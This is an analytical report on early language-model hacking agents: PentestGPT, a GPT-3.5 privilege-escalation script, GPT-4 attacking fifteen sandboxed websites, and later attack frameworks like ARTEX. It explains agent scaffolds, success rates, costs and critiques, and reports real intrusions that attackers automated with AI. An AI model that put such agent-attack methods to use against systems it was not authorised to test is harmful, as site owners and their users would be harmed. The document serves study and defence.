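# Language-model agents that hack websites: the early experiments and how autonomous they were

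## What a hacking agent is and which jobs make up an attack

A language model is a program that produces text in response to text. A language-model agent is a language model inside a larger program that lets it call tools, read the results and decide what to do next. With a web browser and a command line, an agent can search a website for weaknesses and try to exploit them. Researchers began to build hacking agents in 2023, and some soon reported that theirs could work without human help, though what "without human help" covers varies a good deal. An attack also involves deciding what it is for, picking the site, preparing the agent and checking whether the attack worked, and in the early experiments a person often did these jobs.

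The early work falls in a short period. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-4, a large language model (LLM), in March 2023 and opened it to all developers that July. On 6 November 2023 it added the Assistants API, a service that developers could connect their own programs to. *New models and developer products announced at DevDay* (OpenAI, 2023) presented the service as a first step towards "agent-like experiences" in developers' software. It kept the record of a conversation, searched documents that developers uploaded and ran code. Developers had previously had to program much of this themselves. The best-known paper on website hacking, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024), followed in February 2024. It described how GPT-4, working through the Assistants API, attacked fifteen test websites. By the paper's count, building such an agent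 took as few as 85 lines of code.

The models of that time were weak hackers by present standards. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute, AI models in early 2024 completed apprentice-level security tasks just over 10% of the time. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help and by routes that nobody had planted. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

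### The agent loop

A chatbot answers and stops. If someone asks it how to test a login page, it returns text, and nothing happens to any login page until a person acts on that text. If the person wants more help, they have to type in what happened and ask again. An agent does away with this relay by means of a loop:

1. The program sends the model a goal, some standing instructions and a description of the available tools.
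2. The model replies with a proposed action, for example to open a page or run a command.
3. The program carries out the action.
4. The program adds the output to the record of everything so far and sends the record back to the model.
5. The model proposes another action, and the cycle repeats until the program meets a condition for stopping.

The model acts on a website only through other software. Using a feature called function calling, developers describe each tool to the model in words, and the model responds with structured text that names a tool and the values to use with it. Ordinary software then runs the tool with those values. That software, the tools and the standing instructions together make up the scaffold, which people build.

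Fang and colleagues identify three important abilities in an agent: using tools, planning in response to what the tools return, and reading documents. Planning can be as simple as feeding each result back to the model. Without tools, a person has to perform each action and report the outcome to the model.

*An Empirical Evaluation of LLMs for Solving Offensive Security Challenges* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a fairly complete account of one such loop. The team, at New York University, connected GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to an isolated Linux machine where the models could run commands, create files, take compiled programs apart and submit an answer for checking. When a model paused for input, the program running the loop sent it a fixed message telling it to continue. The run ended if the model found the answer, if it gave up, if the record grew too long for the model to take in, or if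 it passed thirty rounds, each consisting of one message or one use of a tool. The researchers added a tool for giving up to save money, after they found that a stuck model would otherwise keep saying in different words that it could make no further progress.

### Websites and their flaws

Most websites have a front end and a back end. The front end is what a visitor's browser displays and runs, such as pages, buttons and forms. The back end is software on the owner's servers that receives requests from the front end and responds to them. It nearly always stores the site's accounts, orders or messages in a database, which it usually accesses using a language called SQL.

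A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not intend, and an exploit is an input or program that takes advantage of it. A one-day vulnerability is public, but some systems still lack the fix. A zero-day vulnerability is unknown to the maker of the software. Some experimenters use "zero-day" more loosely, for a flaw that they did not describe to the agent. This is a much weaker condition, because the model's training data may have described the flaw.

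Three kinds of flaw come up again and again in the website experiments:

- SQL injection lets an attacker pass commands to the database through an input, such as a form field, that the site should treat as plain data.
- Cross-site scripting (XSS) lets an attacker plant a script in a page of a trusted site, so that other visitors' browsers run it.
- Cross-site request forgery (CSRF) tricks the browser of a logged-in user into sending the site a request that the user never meant to make.

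SQL injection involves only the attacker and the site. The other two usually need a victim whose browser carries out the attack, so an experimenter has to simulate a victim to test them. Fang and colleagues left out attacks on the people who run a site, such as deceptive emails to its staff.

### Contests, tests and scores

Researchers have mostly measured hacking agents on exercises that the security profession already used for people. In a capture-the-flag contest (CTF), players look for a hidden string of characters, the flag, and finding it proves that they have solved the challenge. In some contests, teams attack each other's systems while defending their own. Others consist of separate puzzles in fields such as cryptography, web security and the analysis of compiled programs. The puzzles suit experiments because a program can check the answer. They are easier than real attacks in one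 respect, because every player knows that a solution exists.

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a system to find its weaknesses. Under the US standard set out in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8*, it goes beyond automated scanning and imitates real adversaries, within agreed limits on time, resources and skills. IEEE's *Penetration Testing* distinguishes tests by how much the tester is told at the start. In a black-box test, the tester learns only the identity of the target, while in a white-box test the client hands over documentation, source code and network diagrams. Grey-box tests fall in between, and the client might provide an ordinary user account. Agents can also start with more or less information, and a model that works out for itself what is wrong with a site has done more than one that is given a description of the flaw.

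Many of the early experiments used sandboxed websites. These are working sites, each with its own front end, back end and database, that researchers set up for an experiment and keep off the public internet. This isolation protects bystanders and keeps the researchers within the law. Because the researchers set up the site, they choose the target and know its vulnerabilities before the agent starts.

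Two common measures of success give very different scores for the same results. Pass at 5 is the share of tasks solved in at least one of five attempts, while success per attempt is the share of all attempts that succeed. On their fifteen tasks, Fang and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored 73.3% by the first measure (11 of 15 tasks) and 42.7% by the second (32 of 75 attempts).

The gap also depends on how the successes are spread across tasks. If the agent had had the same 42.7% chance on every task, and the attempts had been independent, it would have solved about 94% of the tasks in five tries, since 1 − (1 − 0.427)⁵ ≈ 0.94. The actual figure was lower because the agent solved some tasks every time and never solved four others, so more attempts would have helped less than the average suggests.

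The argument for pass at 5 is that, as Fang and colleagues point out, an attacker needs to get in only once. But each failed attempt costs money and, if the site's owner is alert, risks discovery. Someone or something also has to recognise which of the five attempts worked.

### The six jobs

Security researchers usually divide an attack into technical stages. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses a "cyberattack chain" that runs from reconnaissance through identifying a target and exploiting a vulnerability to the attacker's final objective, such as stealing data. Stages are useful for describing how far an attack got, but less so for settling who did the work, because a person and a model can share any one of them. The six jobs below are this report's own division and follow no published standard. They cut across the stages, because an attacker has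 to choose a next step and carry it out during both reconnaissance and theft.

| Job | What it consists of | The model does it when |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Deciding what the attack is meant to achieve | it adopts an aim that nobody gave it |
| Choosing the target | Picking the site, machine or organisation to attack | it selects a system that nobody pointed it to |
| Supplying knowledge | Providing the facts and techniques that the attack requires | it knows them from training or finds them during the run |
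| Choosing the next step | Deciding what to try, when to persist and when to change course | it decides from the results so far, without hints |
| Carrying it out | Sending the requests and running the commands | the scaffold runs its proposals with no person in between |
| Judging success | Establishing whether the attack worked | it checks the outcome itself, without a person or an answer key |

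Several jobs can be split between the model and people. A model may have general knowledge of SQL injection while people supply a document on a particular technique, or it may pick one site from a list that people drew up. The accurate entry for such a job is "both", with an account of who contributed what.

Shao and colleagues tried two ways of working on the same set of contest puzzles. In the first, a person copied the puzzle into the model, ran the script it wrote, looked at the result and returned any error message for another try. The person could also give hints and corrections. After three wrong answers in a row, the researchers counted the puzzle as a failure. The model proposed the steps, with some steering, and the person carried them out and judged them. Students had worked in a similar way at a university contest in 2023, where teams of one to three people had to get their solutions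 from a language model and hand in the transcript as proof.

In the second way of working, the loop described above, the model chose its steps without hints, the scaffold carried them out, and a program that already held the correct flag judged the result. The other three jobs stayed almost entirely with people, who set the goal of finding the flag, selected the puzzle, and supplied its description and files along with a machine full of suitable software. Judging success is harder on the open internet than in a contest because an attacker there has no answer key.

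Three terms describe the human role over a whole run. In a supervised run, a person relays, approves, corrects or hints while the model works. In an unattended run, people choose the goal and the target, and nobody intervenes between start and end. In self-directed action, the system chooses its own target or goal, or goes beyond the one people gave it.

The word "autonomous" does not distinguish between the last two. Fang and colleagues use it for agents that receive no human feedback as they work, so the agents' runs on the test sites were unattended in the sense above. Percentages can also obscure which jobs people did. Bengio and colleagues cite one AI developer's November 2025 report that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decision points. Picking a victim takes very little effort, so a person could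 do all of that job and barely change such a figure.

Companies that grade the danger of their own models also treat setting the goal as separate from carrying out the attack. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability "Critical", above the "High" level it gave to earlier models, if the model can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention. The second is to plan and execute a new kind of attack on well-defended targets "given only a high level desired goal", which still comes from someone else.

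## Who carries out the commands

In every hacking experiment, a person or a program has to carry out the commands the model writes. Researchers tried both in 2023. The word "automated" does not reliably show which one they used, so finding out requires reading the methods.

### PentestGPT and its task tree

PentestGPT, which appeared in August 2023, relied on a person to carry out its commands, although Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023) present it in *PENTESTGPT* as an "automated penetration testing framework". They first tested how far GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard could get without a framework, using 13 practice machines from the hacking training platforms HackTheBox and VulnHub. They divided the attacks into 182 sub-tasks so that partial progress on a machine would earn some credit.

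GPT-4 did best, completing 95 of the 182 sub-tasks and taking over 5 of the 13 machines. Its successes were nearly all on easy machines. Across all three models, the most common reason for failure was losing track of earlier findings. A single security tool can return thousands of tokens (the fragments in which models process text), and the versions of GPT-4 available then could take in 8,000 or 32,000. When a session exceeded the limit, earlier findings dropped out of the model's input.

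The models also focused on whatever they had found most recently. They kept digging into one service on the machine and rarely returned to another they had noticed at the start. An experienced tester compares several possible attacks and pursues the most promising. The models' habit is a problem when an attack requires combining two findings. On one practice machine, for example, a service accepted uploaded files and a website displayed them. GPT-4 found the upload flaw but never connected it with the website.

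PentestGPT deals with the problem by dividing the work among three modules, each a separate session with the model:

- The reasoning module keeps an overview of the whole test and picks the next task.
- The generation module expands that task into detailed steps and then into exact commands, starting a fresh session each time so that the rest of the test does not distract it.
- The parsing module condenses tool output, web pages and source code before the other two see them.

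The overview is a "pentesting task tree", in effect a nested outline. The whole test is at the top, the services on the machine branch off below it, and the individual tasks at the ends of the branches carry labels such as completed, failed or to do. The reasoning module updates the outline after each result. A check then confirms that it has changed only the tasks at the ends of branches, in case the model has invented changes elsewhere. The module lists the open tasks, estimates which is most likely to lead to success and passes it on.

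Most of the benefit seems to come from this outline. When the researchers removed the reasoning module, the system completed only 53.6% as many sub-tasks as the full version, fewer than GPT-4 completed with no framework. Removing the parsing module made little difference.

| Set-up | Easy machines solved (of 7) | Medium machines solved (of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 1 | 0 |
| Bard alone | 2 | 0 |
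| GPT-4 alone | 4 | 1 |
| PentestGPT with GPT-3.5 | 2 | 0 |
| PentestGPT with GPT-4 | 6 | 2 |

The three chatbots solved neither of the two hard machines, and PentestGPT had trouble with them too. The framework organises the information the model already has about vulnerabilities but adds none, which is probably also why it helped GPT-3.5 so little.

Deng and colleagues report that PentestGPT completed 228.6% more sub-tasks than GPT-3.5 and 58.6% more than GPT-4. These percentages are hard to reconcile with the counts in the same paper. If both refer to PentestGPT with GPT-4, the first implies about 138 completed sub-tasks and the second about 151. The table shows clearly enough that PentestGPT improved on plain GPT-4, but the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

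### What the person did

In the chatbot trials, certified penetration testers carried out every step. The model suggested an action, the tester performed it in the test environment and reported the result, and the model suggested the next one. The testers had to follow the model's instructions exactly, even when they saw an obvious mistake, and add no comments of their own. Deng and colleagues describe the human expert as "purely" an executor.

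There were two exceptions. First, some tools have a graphical interface, which these models could not see or operate. The testers used their own expertise to operate these tools, then described in words what they had done and what had appeared on the screen. Second, when a model's instructions did not fit the installed version of a tool, the testers adjusted them if they judged that the instructions would have been valid for an earlier version. Both tasks required knowledge of the tools but not much ingenuity.

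The researchers write in the paper's introduction that the cycle of prompting, executing and feedback repeats until the model completes the whole test "autonomously", but they also explain there that they executed the suggested operations themselves. "Autonomously" is defensible for one of the six jobs, choosing the next step, since the testers were not supposed to influence that choice. Humans carried out all the commands, and because a person relayed everything, these were supervised runs.

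It is less certain how strictly the rule applied to PentestGPT itself. The paper states the rule for the chatbot trials and says that the later trials used the same experimental environment. PentestGPT also lets the user question the reasoning module and correct the task tree, and it is unclear from the paper whether the testers did so in the scored runs. When discussing the models' errors, the researchers call a human in the loop "vital" for supplying expertise and guidance. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by several members of the team, classes the original PentestGPT as a human-in-the-loop copilot, which seems right.

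The first of two further tests beyond the 13 machines used ten machines that were active on HackTheBox at the time, with five attempts at each. The 2023 paper gives three different counts of the machines PentestGPT solved: four in the introduction, five in the rows of the results table, and six in the total at the foot of the table. Going by the rows, 17 of the 50 attempts succeeded (34%), and the pass-at-5 score was 50%. OpenAI's charges for the model came to $131.50 for all ten machines. That excludes the working time of the person who ran the commands, which would surely have cost more.

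The second test used the 21 puzzles from a 2021 capture-the-flag contest, which had stayed online for practice. PentestGPT solved nine of them in at least one of five attempts. The researchers compared its score with the 2021 results, where it would have placed 24th among 248 teams. Here too the paper gives two scores, 1,500 points in the introduction and 1,400 in the evaluation. The puzzles listed as solved add up to 1,400.

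### A script in place of the person

Other researchers had already found that no person was needed to carry out the commands. In *Getting pwn'd by AI*, Happe and Cito (2023) connected GPT-3.5 to a deliberately vulnerable Linux machine. The model started with an ordinary user account and had to become root, the user with full control of the system. A Python script ran the model's commands in a loop, and in each round it also prompted the model to identify possible weaknesses in the machine from the latest output.

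The script "routinely" gained full control. Happe and Cito ran it some tens of times but report no success rate, so its reliability is unknown and can't be compared with PentestGPT's percentages. The task was also much smaller, since the attacker was already logged in to a single machine known to be vulnerable. When the model succeeded, it usually just looked up what the account was allowed to do and then misused one of those permissions.

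The model had trouble with attacks that needed several steps. It would ask to search for programs with special permissions, then not use the results. Happe and Cito took this as a sign of weak multi-step planning, but could not tell whether the model or their script was at fault. Individual runs varied a good deal because GPT-3.5 tended to concentrate on one aspect of the system, much as the models in the PentestGPT trials did. The script's memory was simply the output of past commands, up to the model's limit of about 4,000 tokens.

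Happe and Cito wanted to give human testers a sparring partner that could suggest ideas when they were stuck. But while PentestGPT, described as "automated", needed a person to carry out the commands, their script ran them itself. People still chose the machine and the goal for the script and provided the account.

The same paper includes trials of two general-purpose agent programs, AgentGPT and AutoGPT. AutoGPT turns a request into a list of smaller tasks and has the model write its own prompts for them. Happe and Cito asked AgentGPT how to gain administrator rights over a company's Windows network, and it produced a document listing methods that real testers use. They asked AutoGPT to plan a penetration test of an actual company, with the company's consent. The researchers, one of whom had more than ten years' experience of such tests, judged the plan realistic.

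A realistic plan is weaker evidence than a successful attack, because a plan can contain a wrong step without anything failing. AutoGPT did take one real action when the researchers pressed it further. It read the company's website and picked out employees whom an attacker might target with deceptive emails, but it declined to scan the network or send any emails. The two programs marketed as autonomous agents mostly wrote plans, while a simple loop around an older model broke into a machine.

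In a third arrangement, software runs the commands, but a person approves each one first. In the summer of 2023, a participant in a training programme for AI safety researchers connected GPT-4 to a Linux machine with the usual hacking software, and in July recorded a demonstration. GPT-4 took over a Windows 7 practice machine using a well-known exploit that had leaked from the US National Security Agency. The session cost $2.40. The researcher read each command before approving it, as a precaution, so this run was also supervised.

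The researcher admitted that the demonstration was somewhat cherry-picked. The machine was one of the easiest on HackTheBox, and GPT-4 may well have seen published solutions to it in training. The researcher tried seven challenges from a list of about 300, and GPT-4 solved two of them, neither reliably. Most of the other challenges on the list involved websites, and a command line alone was seldom enough to solve those. The researcher started to build a browser tool that would summarise pages for the model and let it click buttons and fill in forms, but ran out of time before GPT-4 solved a challenge with it.

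### How much code the loop needs

Within a few months, an unattended loop needed very little code. Fang and colleagues' website agent took 85 lines, and the agent in their follow-up paper on one-day vulnerabilities took 91. PentestGPT had taken 1,900 lines of Python and 740 lines of prompts, and it still needed a person to run the commands.

The figure is accurate, and it shows that an attacker did not need a large engineering team to get a loop running. But it counts only the code that Fang and colleagues had to write themselves, not the whole system. OpenAI's Assistants API, released three months after PentestGPT, provided much of the system's functionality, and other existing software controlled the browser. The figure also leaves out the documents and instructions the researchers gave the agent, and the time it took to find a set-up that worked.

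In the GPT-4 project of summer 2023, reading the model's reply and returning the output were easy, but running the command in between was harder. Some commands take a long time, and the program has to decide whether to wait. Others stop and ask for input, which the program can't distinguish from a command that is still running. Sometimes the model needs several command lines open at once, for instance to keep a server running in one while it tests the connection from another. The researcher eventually used a list of known cases and had the program periodically ask a second copy of GPT-4 whether a command was waiting for input.

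How much the scaffold matters depends on the model inside it. In their 2026 paper, Deng and colleagues ran five existing systems, including the original PentestGPT, on 104 web-security tasks. With GPT-4o, a 2024 model, the systems solved 27% to 39% of the tasks. With GPT-5, they all did better, and the range narrowed to 40% to 49%. Deng and colleagues explain that many features of the older scaffolds compensated for weaknesses that newer models no longer have. For example, summarising tool output is less useful when a model can take in a million tokens.

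An addition that barely changes a program's line count can still have a large effect. When the researchers gave the original PentestGPT the documentation and usage instructions it lacked for some tools, its score on the web tasks rose from 27% to 38%.

Their new version, PentestGPT v2, has ready-made connections to 38 security tools, a memory outside the model and a procedure for estimating how hard a line of attack will be before the agent commits to it. It solved up to 91% of the web tasks, compared with 61% for the best earlier system. It also took over 12 of the 13 machines from the 2023 benchmark. The original PentestGPT, run again for comparison, took over 5 with GPT-4o and 7 with GPT-5, both fewer than the 8 that the 2023 paper reports with the older GPT-4. These lower results are a reason not to rely on the 2023 figure, but they don't prove it wrong, because the models differ and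 results vary between runs.

Memory was still a problem by then. Deng and colleagues sampled 200 failed runs of the five existing systems and attributed 18% of the failures to forgetting, as when an agent found a password early in the attack but no longer had it when it was needed.

Results also differed widely between scaffolds in a test on a working network. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared ten professionals, six existing agents and its own agent scaffold on a university network of about 8,000 machines. A few lines of code are enough to take the person out of the loop, but it takes a good deal more to make an agent effective on a large, untidy network.

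### Ready-made frameworks

Since 2026, attackers have not had to write even the short version. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), published on 30 October, describes recent intrusions in which attackers automated much of the work with "agentic frameworks", ready-made programs that organise several agents. A month earlier, the group had reported that the more advanced attackers were starting to move from simply prompting a model to using such frameworks.

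ARTEX is a penetration-testing program that a developer put on the code-sharing site GitHub in the summer of 2026. According to Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026), an operator gives it a target and an objective. A planner agent breaks the objective into tasks, worker agents carry them out with security tools, and the program records findings and progress in a shared graph.

ARTEX has recognisably the same design as PentestGPT. Its planner fills the role of PentestGPT's reasoning module, and its graph fills that of the task tree. But ARTEX's workers run the tools themselves, whereas PentestGPT printed commands for a person to run. Talos, Cisco's security research arm, adds that ARTEX needs relatively little input once a task has begun.

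The FBI came to a similar view in an alert of 13 November 2026, finding that ARTEX needs minimal human interaction beyond setting the initial objectives and lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*). In 2023, by contrast, Deng and colleagues needed certified testers just to execute the commands faithfully. ARTEX's developer has denied responsibility for crimes committed with it and withdrawn it from GitHub, but copies remain in use.

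Operators still decide whom to attack and why, choose which language model the framework will use, and can connect further tools to it. Some also write instructions in advance. CyberInsider, summarising a Google report on the third quarter of 2026, describes an intrusion in which the attacker combined a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of prewritten files of instructions for the agents. The agents then managed scans and dealt with errors without continuous human input. The files contained the attacker's knowledge, so a person had done part of the thinking before the run started.

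Other operators stay involved throughout. In *ARTEX at Scale*, Trent (2026) stresses that a human operator was directing a hierarchy of agents, "mostly steering, not typing", in a campaign documented by the security company CrowdStrike. An operator who redirects the agents during an attack is supervising the run, even if they enter few commands.

Google reported on 16 November that attackers had moved "beyond manual prompting" to autonomous frameworks of several agents (quoted in Geller, 2026, *Agentic AI frameworks push hacking threat to 'inflection point,' Google warns*). In one case, a framework wrote exploits for already patched flaws and launched them with no human in the loop, according to *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026). *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports the same finding and says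 the exploits were used in real attacks. Writing and launching exploits is the work that PentestGPT had split between the model and the tester. A person may still choose the targets, and with ARTEX, at least, the operator supplies them at the start.

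## The experiment in which GPT-4 attacked fifteen test websites

Happe and Cito's script attacked a single machine on which it already had an account. In February 2024, Fang and colleagues reported on a more ambitious test. In unattended runs, their agent had to find a website's flaw on its own and then exploit it. The study drew wide press coverage and, later that month, a rebuttal from a former penetration tester who thought it showed very little.

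### How the experiment worked

Researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign built fifteen sandboxed websites, each with one vulnerability. They rated four vulnerabilities easy, six medium and five hard. The agent could operate a web browser, use a command line and run Python code. It worked with the text and elements of each page but could not see how the page looked. It also had six public documents about web hacking and detailed instructions, and its score fell sharply without them.

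For each flaw, the researchers defined a goal, such as stealing private user information. An attempt succeeded if the agent reached the goal within ten minutes. They chose that limit because it was the longest run that OpenAI's Assistants API allowed. Each model got five attempts at each flaw, or 75 in all.

The researchers did not tell the agent which flaw a site had. They write that they "simply ask it to autonomously hack the website". It is less clear whether they also told it the goal for each site. That could have helped the agent, because a goal such as logging in with an administrator's changed password strongly hints at the kind of attack needed.

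The researchers tested ten models. Two were OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and the other eight were open models, which anyone can download and run. They chose the open models for their high rankings on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. These included three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2 and two models from the French company Mistral.

### What GPT-4 solved

GPT-4 exploited 11 of the 15 flaws at least once, which gives the pass-at-5 score of 73.3%. The table shows how the successes were distributed. A tool call is a single use of the browser, the command line or the Python interpreter.

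| Flaw | Difficulty | Successes in 5 attempts | Average tool calls per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | Easy | 5 | 6 |
| Cross-site request forgery (CSRF) | Easy | 5 | 5 |
| Cross-site scripting (XSS) | Easy | 4 | 21 |
| Running files already on the server | Easy | 3 | 17 |
| Guessing a login by trying many | Medium | 4 | 28.3 |
| SQL injection that draws on other tables (SQL union) | Medium | 4 | 44.3 |
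| Injecting code into a page template | Medium | 2 | 19.5 |
| Uploading a program disguised as an image | Medium | 2 | 17 |
| XSS that sends an administrator's page to the attacker | Medium | 1 | 48 |
| Bypassing authorisation | Medium | 0 | – |
| Reaching an internal page through the server | Hard | 1 | 29 |
| SQL union without error messages | Hard | 1 | 19 |
| SQL injection with an unusual input | Hard | 0 | – |
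| Manipulating the site's JavaScript | Hard | 0 | – |
| XSS combined with CSRF | Hard | 0 | – |

GPT-4's success rates on the fifteen websites ranged from zero to 100% and averaged 42.7%, but they fell sharply as the flaws got harder. It succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts on the easy flaws (85%), 13 of 30 on the medium ones (43%) and 2 of 25 on the hard ones (8%).

Fang and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 had a 100% success rate on SQL injection and CSRF because they are standard teaching examples, which probably appeared many times in its training data. If so, its perfect scores reflect recall at least as much as skill in investigating an unfamiliar site. Recall is still useful to an attacker, but it is a poor guide to how the model would do on a flaw that few people have written about.

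For three of the eleven flaws it solved, the agent succeeded in only one of five attempts, which is very little evidence of how often an attack works. The usual exact calculation gives a 95% interval from about 0.5% to 72%, and any success rate in that range is reasonably compatible with the result. The agent would have had only a 2.5% chance of succeeding at least once if its true rate were 0.5%, and about the same chance of succeeding no more than once if it were 72%.

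If the true success rate for each of the three flaws were exactly 20%, the agent would have had a 67% chance of solving any given one in five attempts, but only about a 30% chance of solving all three. A repeat of the experiment could easily have produced a lower headline score, which would have been 8 of 15, or 53%, if the agent had solved none of the three. A repeat could also have produced a higher score. No successes in five attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 52%, so GPT-4 may have been able to solve some of the four unsolved flaws.

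The paper describes two of the successful attacks. In one, GPT-4 looked through the site's pages for a promising one, tried a default login, and moved on to a simple SQL injection when the login failed. It then worked out from the source code that a different form of SQL injection should work, and used it. In the other, it suspected a flaw in the site's page template, confirmed this with a small test, then found and retrieved the file it was supposed to steal. Both attacks were short chains of reasoning in which the result of one step determined the next.

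The number of tool calls gives some idea of how long the chains were. Successful attacks took about 20 calls on average, weighting the table's figures by the number of successes. The SQL union attack took 44.3 on average, or 38 without the dead ends, because the agent had to discover the structure of the database before it could extract anything. The highest figure, 48, comes from a flaw that GPT-4 exploited only once. A high count does not necessarily mean a hard problem. The one success on the hard version of the SQL union attack took 19 calls, fewer than half the average for the medium version.

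GPT-4 also tended to miss attacks it was capable of. On the site with the 48-call attack, it tried the right approach only when it started with that approach. Fang and colleagues suggest having the model work through a list of attacks. That would probably raise the score, but people would then be partly choosing the model's next step.

### The other nine models

GPT-3.5 managed only the basic SQL injection. Its overall success rate was 2.7%, or two of 75 attempts, and its pass-at-5 score was 6.7%, or one of the fifteen flaws. The eight open models scored zero on both measures.

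Many of the open models failed because they could not use the tools properly, so their scores are weak evidence of how much they knew about hacking. OpenChat 3.5, a small model with 7 billion parameters, could use the tools. It tried the right kind of attack in 19 of its 75 attempts (25.3%), including all five on the basic SQL injection site and four of five on the file-upload site, but it never adapted its attack to a site's responses well enough to complete the hack.

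Fang and colleagues call the drop from GPT-4 to GPT-3.5 to the open models a "scaling law", a term that normally refers to a regular mathematical relationship between a model's performance and its size or training. Their evidence for such a relationship is thin, because only two models scored above zero and the most capable of the open models was among the smallest. The set-ups also differed, since only the two OpenAI models ran on the Assistants API. The experiment does show that GPT-4, in this scaffold, could exploit most of these flaws at least some of the time, and that the other nine systems could exploit almost none.

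The paper also concludes that "all existing open-source models" were incapable of such attacks, although it tested only eight. Its more cautious forecast, that open models would become able to hack websites with further tuning, has held up better.

### What an attack cost

To estimate the cost, the researchers ran their best agent five times, and OpenAI's charges averaged $4.189 per run. At a success rate of 42.7%, a success takes about 2.3 attempts on average and costs $4.189 / 0.427 = $9.81. The paper presents this as the cost per website.

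The researchers estimated that a security analyst would need about 20 minutes to check a site for one particular vulnerability and would make about five such attempts. At $50 an hour, this comes to $83, which they rounded to $80, about eight times the cost of using the agent.

The $9.81 figure is the average cost of a successful attempt across all the sites. The cost of breaking into a particular site depends on its flaw. At GPT-4's measured success rates, it was $4.19 for the two flaws the agent always exploited and about $21 for those it exploited once in five attempts. There is no basis for an estimate for the four it never exploited. An attacker who does not know in advance which sites the agent can break into must also pay for the failures. Five attempts on each of the fifteen sites would have cost about $314, or $28.56 for each of the eleven sites the agent eventually broke into.

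That is still well below $80, but the $80 is the less reliable figure. No analyst took part in the experiment. The researchers estimated the 20 minutes after carrying out several of the attacks themselves on sites they had built, and someone new to the sites might well have needed longer. But a good analyst might not have needed five attempts. The calculation also includes the cost of the agent's failures, while assuming that the analyst eventually succeeds.

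The estimate leaves out other costs entirely, such as building the agent and, outside a test, finding suitable sites. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their figures are rough and meant only to show that such attacks could be economically feasible. The estimate is adequate for that limited purpose, but it does not support the stronger claim in the university's article *How CS professor and team discovered that LLM agents can hack websites* (Adams, 2024) that the tests showed agents hack more quickly and cheaply than people.

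The estimate also leaves out the cheapest alternative, software that finds and exploits common website flaws. Such software existed for many years before GPT-4 and costs very little to run.

### Rohlf's objections

The main complaint of Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites*, published on 19 February, was that Fang and colleagues had not run existing hacking tools on their fifteen sites for comparison. Rohlf had tested web applications professionally more than 15 years earlier, and recalled that testers were already automating SQL injection then, including the "blind" kind, in which the site returns no useful errors. Existing tools such as sqlmap, which specialises in SQL injection, and Burp, a general web-testing program, could find and exploit the same kinds of flaws as GPT-4. Without the comparison, the experiment could not show whether GPT-4 gave an attacker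 anything new.

The older approach works particularly well on websites because a website that receives a request it can't handle usually returns an error and carries on, whereas a failed attack on other kinds of software may crash the program. A scanner can therefore try hundreds of variations without much intelligence. Failed attempts appear in the site's logs, but sites on the open internet receive many similar requests anyway. Rohlf found it especially odd to include password guessing, which needs a good list of passwords and no reasoning.

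Rohlf also judged the tool-call counts to be similar to, or perhaps slightly lower than, the number of requests a traditional tool would need. That comparison is shaky because it treats each call as one request to the site. The agent could run Python code, and a single script can send any number of requests.

The general objection is still sound despite the paper's reasons for secrecy, because the researchers could have run a scanner on their own sites and reported the score without revealing anything useful to an attacker. They did include scanners in their follow-up study. However, Rohlf goes beyond the evidence in concluding that existing tools do as well or better at lower cost, since Rohlf could not test this either without access to the fifteen sites.

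Invicti's *Will autonomous hacking bots change cybersecurity forever?* (2024) made a similar argument three days later. Invicti sells web scanners, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. It called the research impressive as a demonstration of GPT-4's reasoning, but pointed out that scanners already find many such flaws, exploit them safely and extract proof that they are real. It considered scanners far more reliable than an unpredictable language model. These advantages are a good reason for a company to test its own site with a scanner, but Invicti concedes that they matter much less to criminals, who may not care if an attack is noisy or damages the site.

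Invicti was less convincing when it wrote that OpenAI's safeguards and terms of use made the work impossible to reproduce outside a test environment, and that the researchers had obtained an exemption. Fang and colleagues report that OpenAI's public service did not block the attacks.

A second group of objections concerns what the paper leaves out. It names the fifteen flaws but does not describe the sites, so Rohlf could not tell how complex they were, what language they used or how their owners would have configured them. A SQL injection is much easier to find on a bare page with one form than in a large online shop. The paper also omits the full instructions and the names of the six documents.

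Fang and colleagues say they withheld their instructions and test sites because their results could help people attack real websites, and because security researchers commonly describe a method in general terms without releasing the code, to give others time to put defences in place. They had informed OpenAI before publication and offered researchers further details on request. Rohlf replied that the attacks were not new, that the security community generally values openness, and that publishing the instructions and test sites would probably have put nobody at risk.

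Withholding the instructions is much easier to justify than withholding the test sites. The instructions and documents turned a weak agent into a fairly capable one, and an attacker could have reused them against any site. The test sites were no use to an attacker because nobody depended on them. Publishing them would have let other people run scanners, newer models and human testers on the same tasks. Keeping the instructions secret also had a scientific drawback, because readers cannot check them for hints. The researchers state only that the documents contained no specific instructions for hacking the test sites.

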